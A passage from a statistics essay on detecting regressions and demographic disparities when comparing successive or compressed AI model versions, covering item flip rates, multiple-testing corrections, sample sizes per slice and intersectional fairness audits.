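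The w8a16 result depends on the choice of test. The largest drop is on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with 17 losses and 4 gains. The same variant had a net gain of 25 items on MMLU-Pro, which helped offset the GPQA loss in the pooled test. The GPQA drop may be a real regression. But Kübler and colleagues ran three tests on each of 13 compressed variants, so a p-value of 0.013 would not be surprising even if no variant had got worse. The natural next check would be to test the variant on a fresh set of science questions.

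They count a model as significantly worse if any of the three tests rejects at 0.05. They acknowledge that the Bonferroni bound limits this rule's false alarm rate only to 15%, although the rate was lower in their simulations. This matters for the 0.29-point drop on the 70B model, which they cite as proof of the tests' sensitivity. The pooled p-value of 0.025 would be good evidence if they had committed to that test alone, but a Bonferroni correction for three tests raises it to 0.075.

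### New versions change many more items

Compressed copies usually differ much less from their originals than a new model differs from its predecessor. On MMLU-Pro, the lower-precision versions of Llama-3.1 8B flipped between 2.5% and 10.3% of items, but the version with some weights removed flipped 20%. On the same benchmark, Sheng and Lu counted flips on about 18% of items between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 and about 26% between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. The gap can shrink when models write out their reasoning. In a version of MMLU-Pro that requires this, Kübler and colleagues found flips on 15% of items for KV-FP8 and 21% for a 4-bit version.

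Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 comparisons, each comparing a compressed model with its original on one task. The median flip rate was 12%, more than five times the median change in score. For recent releases from one vendor, the median flip rate was 4.8%. The two scores were identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of these the models got different items right.

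The measured change in accuracy is noisier when more items flip between the two models. At the 26% flip rate of the Qwen update, a net drop of 0.29 points on 20,282 items would have a p-value of about 0.21 instead of 0.025. On a 500-item slice, the standard error would be 2.3 points, and only a drop of about 6.4 points or more would raise an alarm after correction for multiple tests.

Noise also makes it easier to pass a rule that releases any model without a detected regression. In one simulation in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026), such a rule released 99.7% of models whose loss on one of 32 slices slightly exceeded the permitted margin.

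Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, studied what happens to individual items when a model is updated. The study used 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions, 500 each from physics, law, psychology and economics, and asked each model every question ten times. It counted a question as reliably changed if the share of correct answers moved by more than the randomness of the answers would explain. From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, accuracy rose by 2.8 points, but this small gain was the balance of 306 questions that became reliably better and 254 that became reliably worse. The update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 also moved questions in both directions. (The paper gives the number of changed questions as 426 in one place and 591 in another, but losses are nearly as common as gains by either count.)

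Among the questions whose results changed, Llama 3.1 had more losses than gains in physics, as did Qwen3 in law, while both improved in the other three subjects. The mix of gains and losses differed between subjects by more than chance would explain. This difference is weaker evidence of a decline in physics or law than a significant loss in a separate test of that subject would be.

Cacioli also compared the repeated runs with single runs of the two Llama models at their least random setting. In the single runs, 329 of 1,997 questions flipped, and a quarter of those flips were not reliable changes. The single runs also missed 42% of the changes found in the repeated runs. Unreliable flips don't invalidate the coin test as long as they go both ways equally often, but they make a real loss harder to detect. Running each question several times reduces this noise without adding new questions.

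A shortcut that works well for compressed models would work badly for an update as large as Qwen's. Questions whose results never flip take compute to run but add no evidence, so Kübler and colleagues ran the original model ten times on MMLU-Pro and removed every question whose result was always the same. This cut the benchmark nearly in half but kept 86% and 89% of the flips for two compressed variants. Qwen2.5, however, was always right or always wrong on 1,716 of Cacioli's 2,000 questions, so its results varied on only 284. The shortcut would therefore have missed at least 276 of the 560 reliable changes.

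### Comparing more than two models

Developers often compare several candidate or competing models at once, so the number of tests grows with the number of pairs. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a Python library that takes a table of item-by-item results, runs McNemar or permutation tests on every pair, and applies a Holm correction across all of them. It can also calculate confidence intervals that account for groups of related items.

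As a demonstration, Chandrahas reanalyses the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 questions. After correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking are not significant, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.8-point lead over GPT-4o. But the item-by-item results were not public, so Chandrahas had to treat the scores as independent, and notes that a paired test could find more significant gaps. If those two models disagreed on 10% of the questions, a 0.8-point lead would be three standard errors and would remain significant after the correction.

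A more elaborate analysis can also fail to use the pairing. Mandujano Reyes compares six AI models with a random-effects model, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between questions. A first version accounted for each question's subject but not for the question itself, and its standard error for the difference between two models was 1.57 points, close to the unpaired figure. Adding a term for each question reduced it to 1.30, almost the same as the 1.28 from a paired test. Even with that term, one of the three differences that had remained significant after correction in the paired tests narrowly missed the threshold.

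*CADEngBench* (2026), a benchmark for computer-aided design, applies exact McNemar tests to all 28 pairs of eight models. It uses a separate Holm correction for each metric, which limits the chance of any false finding to 5% within a metric, but the chance across all metrics can be higher. On the physics simulation tasks, which have fewer comparable results, no difference remains significant after correction. The benchmark's documentation describes this as insufficient evidence of a difference, not as evidence that the models perform equally well.

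## Whether the trial tradeoff holds for a suite with many slices

In the trials that Rosenblum and colleagues studied, a sponsor could give up two points of overall power and gain 12 points of power to detect a benefit confined to one subgroup. A developer with 20 slices can make the same kind of exchange, sometimes gaining more power for each point lost. But this barely helps detect changes of 2 or 3 points in a slice's score, because 500 items are too few to detect them reliably whatever share of alpha the slice receives.

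### Dividing alpha in the running example

The power formula can be turned around to give the smallest true difference that a test will usually detect, as Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, does for two-sided tests. For a one-sided test with 80% power, that difference is

$$\delta_{\min} = (z_{1-a} + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{f}{n}},$$

where $a$ is the alpha given to the test and $z_{1-a}$ is the matching critical value (1.645 when $a$ is 0.05). The table applies this to several ways of splitting 0.05 between the overall test and the 20 slices.

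| Alpha for the overall test | Alpha for each slice | Detectable overall difference | Detectable slice difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | None | 0.79 points | – |
| 0.04 | 0.0005 | 0.82 points | 5.8 points |
| 0.025 | 0.00125 | 0.89 points | 5.5 points |
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 1.00 points | 5.3 points |
| None | 0.0025 | – | 5.2 points |

Giving half of alpha to the slices raises the smallest difference the overall test can detect by only a tenth of a point. But it doesn't help the slices much, since even if a developer gave them all of alpha, the smallest detectable difference in a slice would be 5.2 points. That is 6.6 times the 0.79 points for the overall test. The smaller sample in each slice accounts for a factor of 4.5, and the correction for 20 tests for only 1.5.

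The correction stays fairly modest even for very large families. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of AI models as stand-ins for survey respondents, compares 37 models in pairs, with 100 paired observations per comparison. Correcting for all 666 pairs raises the smallest detectable difference from 0.28 to 0.48 standard deviations. Bringing it back down to 0.28 would take about three times as many observations. For 20 slices, the correction slightly more than doubles the number of items needed.

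Reserving some alpha for the slices is most useful when the model has improved on only one of them. Suppose one slice gains 5 points and the other 19 stay level, so the overall gain is 0.25 points. Testing the slices only after a significant overall result, with Holm's correction, detects the improvement about 17% of the time. Splitting alpha into 0.04 for the overall test and 0.0005 for each slice raises this to 60%. The power to detect a true overall gain of 1 point falls only from 94% to 92%, so the split gains much more power for each point lost than it did in the trials. For a 3-point gain on one slice, though, the same split raises power only from about 5% to 12%.

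Many releases don't involve a trade at all. If the true overall gain is 2 points, the overall test is practically certain to reject even at 0.025, and under a graphical procedure its alpha then passes to the slices. (Regression alarms are different. They should never wait for a significant overall loss, because a model that has improved on average will almost never show one.)

### Suites that resemble a trial

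Rosenblum and colleagues made their trial just large enough for 90% overall power at the smallest effect that matters. By that standard, the running example would need about 8,560 items if the smallest overall gain that matters is 1 point, and 2,140 if it is 2 points. A suite of 10,000 items is therefore sized much like their trial if the threshold is 1 point, but is more than four times as large as necessary if it is 2.

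Suites that experts grade by hand are much closer to a trial. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 professional tasks from 44 occupations, and 220 of them, five per occupation, have been released. Experts compare unlabelled pieces of work side by side, and each comparison takes more than an hour. The original baseline was the work of human professionals, but the same method could compare a new model with its predecessor.

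Suppose experts give one verdict on each of the 220 tasks and never call a tie. Every task then counts as a flip, and the standard error of the net preference is 6.7 points. If the experts prefer the new model 60% of the time, a net lead of 20 points, the overall test has about 90% power at the 0.05 level and 84% at the 0.025 level, which is a meaningful loss. The two-subgroup results from the trials should apply quite well to a developer who divides the tasks into two equal groups, such as text-only work and work with other kinds of files.

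The trial tradeoff doesn't hold for the 44 occupations. Even if experts prefer the new model on all five tasks in an occupation, the p-value is 1/32, or 0.031, and a Bonferroni correction for 44 occupations requires a p-value of at most 0.0011, so no result could be significant. With the full set's 30 tasks per occupation, the new model would have to win at least 24 for a significant result.

### The correlation between a slice and the overall result

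In the trials, the overall and subgroup tests shared so much data that a sponsor could save alpha by allowing for the overlap. To see how much a developer could save, write $w_j$ for a slice's weight in the overall difference and $v_j$ for the variance of its measured difference. If the slices share no items,

$$\mathrm{corr}(z_{\text{all}}, z_j) = \frac{w_j\sqrt{v_j}}{\sqrt{\sum_k w_k^2 v_k}}.$$

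When all items are equally variable and each slice's weight matches its share of the items, the correlation between a slice's result and the overall result is the square root of that share. The correlation is 0.79 for the subgroup with 63% of patients in the maraviroc trials, but only 0.22 for a slice with 5% of the items. A noisier slice has a higher correlation. If that slice had a flip rate of 26% and the others 10%, its correlation would be 0.35.

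At a correlation of 0.22, allowing for the correlations barely lowers the threshold. If the overall test and the 20 slices share alpha equally, the threshold on a slice falls from 3.99 to 3.97 points.

Overlap between the slices themselves can help slightly more. *ATHOS* (Xiao Wang, 2026) examines 221 overlapping subgroups in an HIV trial, with an average correlation of 0.27. Allowing for the overlap lowers the first critical value from 3.69 to 3.48, which reduces the sample needed for 80% power by about 9%. In two comparisons from that trial, a procedure that uses the overlap confirmed a benefit in 188 subgroups and 73 subgroups, while Holm's procedure did so in 179 and 62. A developer who crosses languages with topics and difficulty levels might see similar gains.

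### Why Rosenbaum's procedure fails with 20 slices

Rosenbaum's procedure tests every subgroup at the full 0.05 after a significant overall result. It was nearly optimal for a sponsor who wanted to keep full overall power. The procedure applies the general approach in Rosenbaum (2008), *Testing hypotheses in order*. That approach is valid if at most one null hypothesis in each step can be true when all those in the earlier steps are false, as Bartroff and Song (2013) restate in *A Rejection Principle for Sequential Tests of Multiple Hypotheses*.

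Two subgroups always meet this condition. With 20 slices, a positive average rules out only the case in which all 20 null hypotheses are true, so up to 19 can still be true.

Suppose an update raises the mathematics score by 30 points and changes nothing else. The overall gain is 1.5 points, so the overall test rejects almost every time, and the developer goes on to test the 19 unchanged slices at 0.05 each. The familywise error rate is then

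$$1 - 0.95^{19} = 62\%.$$

An update this lopsided is plausible, given the 23.6-point gain on competition mathematics that Sheng and Lu reported for Llama 3.1. Even with three slices, the familywise error rate can reach almost 10%.

The developer can repair it by testing each of $m$ slices at $0.05/(m-1)$ after the overall rejection, since at most $m-1$ of their null hypotheses can be true. With two slices, this is exactly Rosenbaum's procedure. With 20, each slice gets 0.05/19 instead of 0.05/20, and the threshold falls from 3.97 points to 3.95. *A powerful approach to the study of moderate effect modification* (2017) describes the older idea behind this repair, Shaffer's 1986 strengthening of Holm's method, which uses logical connections between hypotheses. The threshold barely changes with 20 slices because the connection between the overall average and its slices, which is strong when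 there are two, is very weak when there are that many.

The rule of naming the slice with the largest gain after a significant overall result also fails with many slices, although it was safe for two equal subgroups. If ten slices gain 1 point and ten stay level, the overall test rejects 47% of the time. The largest measured gain is on an unchanged slice 19% of the time, whether or not the overall test rejects, so the rule makes a false claim about 9% of the time.

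A developer also cannot compute the optimal procedure as Rosenblum and colleagues did. Their grid for two z-statistics had about 250,000 squares, and an equally fine grid for 20 z-statistics would have about $10^{54}$ cells.

### Items needed for each claim

Since alpha can't solve the problem, the developer has to consider how many items each slice needs. Solving the earlier formula for $n$ gives

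$$n = \frac{(z_{1-a} + z_{1-b})^2 f}{\delta^2},$$

where $b$ is the permitted chance of missing a true difference $\delta$. For a 2-point difference and a flip rate of 10%, a single uncorrected test with 80% power needs about 1,550 items, three times as many as a slice has. With a Bonferroni correction for 20 slices, it needs about 3,330.

Showing that the new model is no worse on any slice takes even more items. For an 80% chance of showing this on all slices together, each slice's test needs 99% power. That takes just over 3,900 items per slice, assuming a 2-point margin and two equally good models.

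| Claim | Items per slice, 10% flips | Items per slice, 20% flips | Items per slice, 26% flips | Whole suite, 10% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change on one slice, uncorrected | 1,550 | 3,090 | 4,020 | 31,000 |
| Change on one slice, corrected for 20 | 3,330 | 6,660 | 8,650 | 67,000 |
| No worse on all 20 slices | 3,940 | 7,890 | 10,250 | 79,000 |

The number of items needed to detect a given difference grows in proportion to the flip rate, and the smallest detectable difference for a fixed number of items grows with its square root. At 20% flips, the smallest detectable differences rise from 0.79 and 0.89 points to 1.11 and 1.25 for the overall test, and from 5.5 to 7.7 points for a slice. At 26%, the flip rate for the update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 on MMLU-Pro, the slice figure is 8.8 points. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, or about 860 per subject. At the same 26% flip rate,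 a test on a subject of that size could detect a difference of about 4.3 points without correction and 6.1 with it.

The last row of the table is sensitive to the new model's true quality. If the new model is a point better than its predecessor on every slice, it is 3 points above the margin instead of 2, and 1,750 items per slice are enough. If it is a point worse on one slice, which the margin allows, that slice needs almost 15,800 items for 99% power.

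Kotawala tested the two-sided version of the formula on three real pairs of models and found that samples of the recommended size gave power within three percentage points of 80%. Standard sample-size calculators, however, can lead users to test too few items. For models that score 65% and 60%, with a correlation of 0.30 between their results, a two-sided paired test needs 1,028 items. Three of the five formulas and tools that Kotawala compared give 515 if the user multiplies their output for independent samples by 0.7 to allow for the pairing. This answer is too low because their output includes the variance of only one model's score.

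### Oversampling small slices

A suite that mirrors user traffic has few items in its rarer slices. If 1% of traffic is in some language, a suite of 10,000 items has 100 in that language, and an uncorrected test can detect only a difference of 7.9 points or more. Raising that slice to 1,550 items would take a suite of 155,000 if every slice grew in proportion, but only 1,450 additional items if that language were oversampled.

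The overall score then needs reweighting. The language would make up 13.5% of the enlarged suite, so a 5-point drop there would lower the plain average by 0.68 points, although the drop across all traffic is only 0.05. The developer avoids this by averaging within each slice first and then applying the stated weights:

$$d_{\text{all}} = \sum_j w_j d_j, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\sum_j \frac{w_j^2 f_j}{n_j}}.$$

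Rosenblum and colleagues build their overall statistic the same way, weighting each subgroup's average effect by its share of the population. The extra items barely change the overall standard error, which remains 0.31 points.

When the total number of items is fixed, oversampling some slices makes differences harder to detect on the others. Suppose the developer in the running example decides that four slices matter most, gives each of them 1,550 items and divides the other 3,800 among the remaining 16. With the original equal weights and no correction, the detectable difference falls from 3.5 points to 2.0 on the four chosen slices and rises to 5.1 on the others. The detectable overall difference rises from 0.79 points to 1.04. This tradeoff between overall and subgroup power is much sharper than any produced by dividing alpha.

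The new items also have to be hard enough. If the developer doubles a slice by adding questions that both models always get right, the flip rate and the average difference both halve, and the formula from Kübler and colleagues implies that the power does not change.

### When new items cost too much

For expert work, the required sample sizes soon become unrealistic. Detecting a 60% preference for the new model with 80% power takes about 155 tasks per occupation, even without correcting for multiple comparisons. The full GDPval set has 30 tasks for each of its 44 occupations, so it would need about 5,500 more in total. Its tasks take a professional seven hours on average, so completing the additional ones would take one person almost 20 years of full-time work, not counting review or grading.

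Extensions of such suites may also add breadth. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) describes 83 more tasks, which cover 36 new occupations. Their median estimated expert time is 4.0 hours, compared with 2.34 for the public GDPval tasks. The combined set has 303 tasks across 80 occupations, an average of fewer than four each, so it represents more kinds of work but makes it even harder to tell where a model has changed.

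Automated grading saves expert time but adds noise. Patwardhan and colleagues' automated grader agrees with human experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% agreement between experts, but they don't consider it a full substitute. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) analyses 350,000 scores that AI judges gave on a scale from 0 to 5. At the benchmarks' normal sizes, the smallest differences they could detect ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points, while the median improvement in a sample of published papers was 0.28. Adding items helps only up to a limit. On MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, one judge needed 77 items to reach a reliability that two judges reached with 30, and no number of items was enough for a slightly higher reliability. This limit applies only to scoring each answer separately against a rubric.

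A developer can also grade the items in batches and stop early on slices where the result is already clear. Each look at the data is another chance of a false finding, so the threshold has to be stricter. Bartroff and Song applied such a design to medical data with 31 sets of measurements. Allowing up to five looks lowered the p-value required at each look from 0.05 to 0.0068, but the average number of sets needed fell to 18.9. In their simulation of a search for the highest safe dose, the two most harmful doses needed on average only 2.6 and 8.9 of the 50 planned observations. However, the design identified the right dose 82% of the time, against 90% with the full sample. Most of the saving comes from large effects, so a developer would save expert hours on slices that had changed a lot but would still need nearly all the items to settle a difference of 2 points.

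## Demographic slices and changes in disparity

Demographic slices are harder to define than slices such as Spanish or mathematics, which a developer can recognise by reading the items. "How well the model works for Kenyans" could refer to Kenyans who use the model, to Kenyans who appear in a text or image, or to text in Swahili. A model can improve on one of these slices while getting worse on another.

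### Users, subjects and languages

OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* uses a user's name as a sign of their group and covers two genders, four races and ethnicities, and 66 tasks. Changing the name can show whether the model answers differently, but not whether real women and men get equally good answers, because they may also ask different questions or word them differently. OpenAI acknowledges that not all users share their names and that other information probably affects the answers.

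*Prompt Fairness* (Zhong, Teku and Tandon, 2025) compares a model's answers to the same question phrased in the styles of different user groups. On the paper's scale, the divergence between groups was typically 0.14 to 0.22 and reached 0.28. Different answers can be equally good, so divergence alone doesn't show that any group is worse off.

In many medical tests, the demographic label describes the patient, but the user is probably a clinician. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* analyses 25,380 assessments of dental X-rays with demographic details in the prompt. Claude gave Black patients worse prognoses, while GPT-5.4's prognoses did not vary by race. Such a test shows whether stating a label changes a recommendation, but the effect on real patients also depends on how often their records state it.

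*Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) reports that an AI judge consistently rated answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew below those in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. Answers written in English and translated into Hindi scored higher than answers written in Hindi and translated into English, so a penalty for Hindi text alone does not explain Hindi's low scores.

A Swahili slice covers people who write to the model in Swahili, but many Swahili speakers write to it in English. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) tested 34 open-weight models on 190,911 English prompts of varying fluency and found that the least fluent prompts got substantially worse responses than the most fluent. A new model could therefore improve on every language slice and still serve second-language speakers badly.

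### A loss for one group and a wider gap

Suppose the predecessor scores 80% on the slice for group A and 85% on the slice for group B. The developer might ask whether the new model is worse for group A or whether the gap between the groups has widened, and these questions can have different answers.

| New score for A | New score for B | New gap | Is A worse off? | Has the gap widened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
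| 81% | 91% | 10 points | No | Yes |
| 77% | 82% | 5 points | Yes | No |
| 80% | 80% | None | No, but B is | No |
| 77% | 87% | 10 points | Yes | Yes |

In the first row, the model improves for both groups, but the gap between them doubles. In the third row, the gap closes only because the model got worse for group B.

The two questions need separate null hypotheses. Write $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$ for the new model's true gain on each slice. A regression alarm for group A tests the hypothesis $\delta_A \ge 0$. For the gap, write $A_0$ and $B_0$ for the predecessor's scores and $A_1$ and $B_1$ for the new model's. The change in the gap is

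$$(B_1 - A_1) - (B_0 - A_0) = (B_1 - B_0) - (A_1 - A_0) = \delta_B - \delta_A.$$

This is a difference of differences, and the null hypothesis is $\delta_B - \delta_A \le 0$. If the slices share no items, their variances add. With 500 items per group and a 10% flip rate,

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.1}{500} + \frac{0.1}{500}} = 2.0 \text{ points}.$$

For 80% power at the 0.05 level, the gap has to widen by $(1.645 + 0.84) \times 2.0$, or about 5 points, even before any correction. For the same power, a drop in group A alone has to be 3.5 points. Detecting a change in the gap takes twice as many items per group as detecting a change of the same size in one group.

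With 20 groups there are 190 pairs, and a Bonferroni correction for all of them raises the detectable change to 8.6 points. The developer could instead compare each group with the other 19 combined. The standard error is then 1.45 points, and the detectable change is 3.6 points without correction and 5.3 points with a Bonferroni correction for the 20 comparisons.

Tests that swap demographic labels can be more precise because every group gets the same cases. If the item-by-item changes for two labels have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference between them falls from 2.0 points to 0.9.

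The developer also has to choose in advance whether to measure disparity as a difference or a ratio. Suppose error rates fall from 20% to 12% for group A and from 10% to 5% for group B. The gap narrows from 10 points to 7, but group A's error rate rises from 2 to 2.4 times group B's. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* (Tanniou, van der Tweel and colleagues, 2016) describes the same problem in trials, where a treatment effect that is uniform as a ratio can't also be uniform as a difference.

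### The bias in absolute gaps

Fairness reports often give the size of a gap without saying which group is ahead. Size alone is a poor basis for a test because random error makes small gaps look larger. If a model is 89% accurate for each of two groups of 500, the size of the measured gap will average about 1.6 points even though the true gap is zero.

Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, show how chance distorts a comparison of group gaps between model versions. In one example, the groups have 500 and 2,000 observations, the old model is equally accurate for both, and the new model has a true accuracy gap of 5 points. Chance adds about 2 points to the old model's measured gap and almost nothing to the new model's, so the estimated increase averages 3 points instead of 5. Averaging over ten reporting periods makes the estimate more stable but leaves the bias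 unchanged.

The method for calculating confidence intervals also matters. In 2,000 simulated audits, Ceross and Zhu replaced one standard bootstrap interval with another of the same width. Correct conclusions rose from 78 to 376, but wrong ones rose from 3 to 43, including 13 false reports that disparity had fallen.

The signed difference $\delta_B - \delta_A$ avoids the bias, as long as the developer names the two groups in advance. The developer should still report each group's change. In an employment example based on US census data, Ceross and Zhu found that updating narrowed the average gap in false positive rates between Black and white people by 0.69 points, but the rate for Black people rose by 0.56 points. When they weighted the same records to represent the population, the gap widened by 0.53 points.

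### What updates have done to gaps

In the largest of these studies of updating, *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) examined surgical risk models using data from 1.74 million operations at US veterans' hospitals. They trained the models on data from 2013 and followed them to 2023, with and without updates. The updates widened some gaps, narrowed others and left the rest unchanged.

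Davis and colleagues recalibrated the hospital readmission model six times. Together, these updates improved its calibration (how well predicted risks matched actual rates) for both sexes. They helped men more, so the gap between the sexes tended to grow, although not significantly. Men accounted for 91% of the operations, and the team chose updates by their effect on the whole population. For pneumonia, the original model's calibration gap narrowed over time because its predictions for men got worse while those for women held steady.

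Newer language models do not reliably treat groups more evenly. In *New Model, Old Risks*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 on 500 emergency cases, presenting each case once with each of 32 patient labels and once with no label. They found no improvement over GPT-4o. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended a mental-health assessment in every case, whereas GPT-4o did so in roughly 41% to 73% of cases for comparable groups. Comparing each label with the unlabelled cases on four questions gives 128 comparisons. About six would pass an uncorrected 0.05 threshold by chance, but chance would not explain a rate of 100%.

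Scimex's *New AI models still reproduce racial and gender stereotypes in medicine* reports a similar pattern when models invent patients. OpenAI's o3-mini misrepresented the patients' racial mix by a median of 44%, compared with 15% for the earlier GPT-4.

Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for these tests. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) compares models that grade call-centre workers. Four models with accuracies between 79% and 83% changed their verdicts in 6.3% to 10.9% of cases when only demographic details changed.

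### Sixty intersectional groups

A model may work well for women and for older people but badly for older women. Crossing two genders with five racial or ethnic groups and six age bands gives 60 cells. With 10,000 items, each cell has about 167 items and a standard error of 2.4 points. The smallest drop that a test detects with 80% power is 6.1 points without correction and 9.8 points with a Bonferroni correction for 60 tests.

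A drop of 9.8 points is close to the largest possible at a 10% flip rate. A cell would have about 17 flips, and at least 16 would have to be losses for the exact coin test to detect a drop. If the flip rate were 20%, the detectable drop would be about 14 points.

Real cells are also uneven in size. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) divides 5,000 diabetes patients into 32 groups by race, age and gender. Only six of the 2,689 women are Hispanic and over 80, and eight of the 32 groups have fewer than ten patients. If a developer compared two models on these patients and corrected for 32 groups, the coin test could never reach significance in those eight groups. Even nine losses out of nine give a p-value of 0.0020, above the corrected threshold of 0.0016.

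The developer could instead test the two genders, five racial or ethnic groups and six age bands separately. That takes only 13 tests, which could detect drops of 1.6 to 2.7 points after correction. But a 10-point drop in a single cell would lower its age band's average by only 1 point and its gender's average by a third of a point, so these tests would usually miss it.

### Certifying groups and flagging them

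Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, distinguish certificates, which are claims that a model is adequate for a group, from flags, which are warnings that it is not. They consider a false certificate worse than a false flag, so they control the familywise error rate for certificates. For flags, they control only the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are false.

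One method certifies groups by repeatedly resampling the data and recording the largest error across all groups, scaled so that tiny groups do not dominate. The distribution of these maxima gives limits that hold for every group at once. Like other resampling methods, it allows for overlap between groups.

The guarantee holds only for large samples. In one simulation with a 10% target, the chance of at least one false certificate was 14.5% with 100 observations, 17% with 400 and 9.5% with 1,600. In another, the share of qualifying groups that the method certified rose from 14.5% with 100 observations to 71% with 1,600.

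Cherian and Candès also audited COMPAS, an algorithm that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, using data on 6,781 people. They looked for combinations of race, sex and age with a false positive rate at least 5 points above average, and limited the false discovery rate to 10%. The paper gives the number of groups as 58 in one place and 48 in another. The method flagged young African-American defendants, as earlier work on race would suggest, but also nearly every other group under 25.

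A developer could use this approach to test both claims about group A, with an outcome of +1, 0 or −1 for each item, as in the running example. Comparing a group's average with zero tests whether the new model is worse for that group, and comparing it with the overall difference tests whether the group has fallen behind. For overlapping groups, one of the proofs covers flags only when outcomes take two values, so it would not fully apply here, though Cherian and Candès expect the method to work more widely.

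Better tests may help somewhat with small groups. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) simulates 1,000 observations split among 26 disjoint groups, or about 38 per group. One of its new tests detects more violations than the ordinary t-test when both use the same false-discovery procedure, especially when the data are skewed.

### Borrowing data from related groups

Herlihy and colleagues estimate a small group's result partly from groups that share its race, age or gender. They fit a regression with a term for each attribute, a term for each of the 32 combinations and some clinical information. A penalty pulls the terms towards zero unless the data support them. With no penalty, the regression returns each group's own average, while a very large penalty gives every group the same value. They use cross-validation to choose a level in between.

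In tests on repeated samples of 5,000 from about 74,000 hospital admissions, the method was much more accurate than averaging each group separately, particularly for groups of 25 or fewer. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. A competing method had narrower intervals but missed the true value too often.

A 20% reduction in width is equivalent to having about 56% more data. If a release comparison achieved this reduction, the smallest detectable drop in one of the 60 cells would decrease from 9.8 points to about 7.8. The method works best when related groups change together. If an update harms only older Hispanic women, the method will pull their estimate towards those of groups that the update did not harm.

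The regression can also test whether a combination of attributes matters beyond the separate effect of each attribute. Herlihy and colleagues applied it to speech recognition, using 4,282 recordings of 105 speakers. Treating the recordings as independent gave strong evidence (p < 0.001) of an extra effect for combinations of race and gender. Averaging the recordings by speaker removed that evidence, although race and gender still mattered separately.

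### Missing and inferred labels

All these calculations assume that the developer knows each person's group. Davis and colleagues had self-reported race and sex, but compared only Black and white patients because other groups were too small. AI developers often lack such records and may infer the group from a name or writing style. Herlihy and colleagues warn that assigning people to contested categories such as race is difficult and can put members of marginalised groups at risk.

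Wrong labels usually hide differences between groups. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of users and an inferred label is right 90% of the time for members and non-members alike. Of every 100 users, the label correctly picks out nine members of the minority and wrongly adds nine other people, so only half of the labelled slice belongs to the minority.

If the new model is 4 points worse for the minority and unchanged for everyone else, the labelled slice falls by only 2 points, because only half of its items belong to the minority. With 500 items, an uncorrected alarm detects the drop 41% of the time, compared with 88% if the labels were correct. With a 3-point non-inferiority margin, the slice passes 17% of the time, compared with 1% if the labels were correct. Adding items with the same kind of label makes a wrong pass more likely, because it gives stronger evidence that the slice has fallen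 by less than 3 points.

If half the demographic labels are missing at random, the standard error of a change in the gap rises from 2.0 points to 2.8. Missing labels can also bias the result in either direction, because people who share their names or demographic details may differ from those who don't. A larger sample of people who share these details provides no information about those who don't.

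### Whom a strict correction protects

Correcting regression tests for multiple comparisons makes real losses easier to miss, especially in small groups, where a loss of a given size is less likely to reach significance. In the 60-cell example, a developer could truthfully report "no significant regression in any group after correction" even if one group had lost 8 points.

Trial statisticians have considered looser thresholds for small subgroups. Tanniou and colleagues describe a proposal by Koch and Schwartz to test for benefit at the 0.05 level in subgroups with more than 70% of patients, at 0.15 in those with about half, and at 0.25 in those with 30% or fewer. The looser thresholds are meant to give the subgroup test about as much power as the overall test. If a subgroup still shows no benefit, the reviewer has reason to doubt that the overall result applies to it.

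Setting regression alarms at the 0.25 level would detect a drop of 3.7 points in one of the 60 cells, but it would also produce about 15 false alarms on a harmless release. Checking those alarms with fresh samples of the same size would take 2,500 new items, many from the groups for which items are hardest to find.

Distinguishing certificates from flags answers much of this objection. The claim that no group is worse off is a certificate, so it requires a non-inferiority test on every group. Alarms are flags, so a looser standard is appropriate for them.

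But the certificate would be very hard to earn. An unchanged model would have an 80% chance of being certified on all 60 cells only if the margin were almost 11 points, which is too wide to be reassuring. For most small groups, the accurate conclusion is that the data are inconclusive. Herlihy and colleagues reach that conclusion about their diabetes data. They find no detectable variation between groups in the rate of missed high-risk patients, but they attribute this to small samples and do not treat it as evidence that the groups fare equally well.

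## Where evaluation suites break the assumptions

Bonferroni and Holm correct only for the number of tests, so they keep the FWER at 5% only if each separate test has its stated error rate. A p-value from an evaluation suite also depends on when the developer chose the slices and prompts, what the items represent, whether they are independent, and whether the suite measures both models equally well. A problem with any of these may lead to more false findings, less power, or a valid answer to the wrong question.

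### Choices made after seeing the scores

Suppose a developer looks through 200 possible slices after the results are in, reports the 20 with the largest gains and applies a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests. If the slices were independent and nothing had improved, at least one would still show a statistically significant gain 39% of the time.

Checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training, cause the same problem. Suppose five checkpoints are all exactly as good as the predecessor. The developer picks the one with the highest score on the suite and then tests it on the same suite. The overall test wrongly rejects about 17% of the time instead of 5%, and the measured gain is on average 0.26 points too high. (These figures assume that the checkpoints resemble one another no more than they resemble the predecessor. With more similar checkpoints, both would be smaller.)

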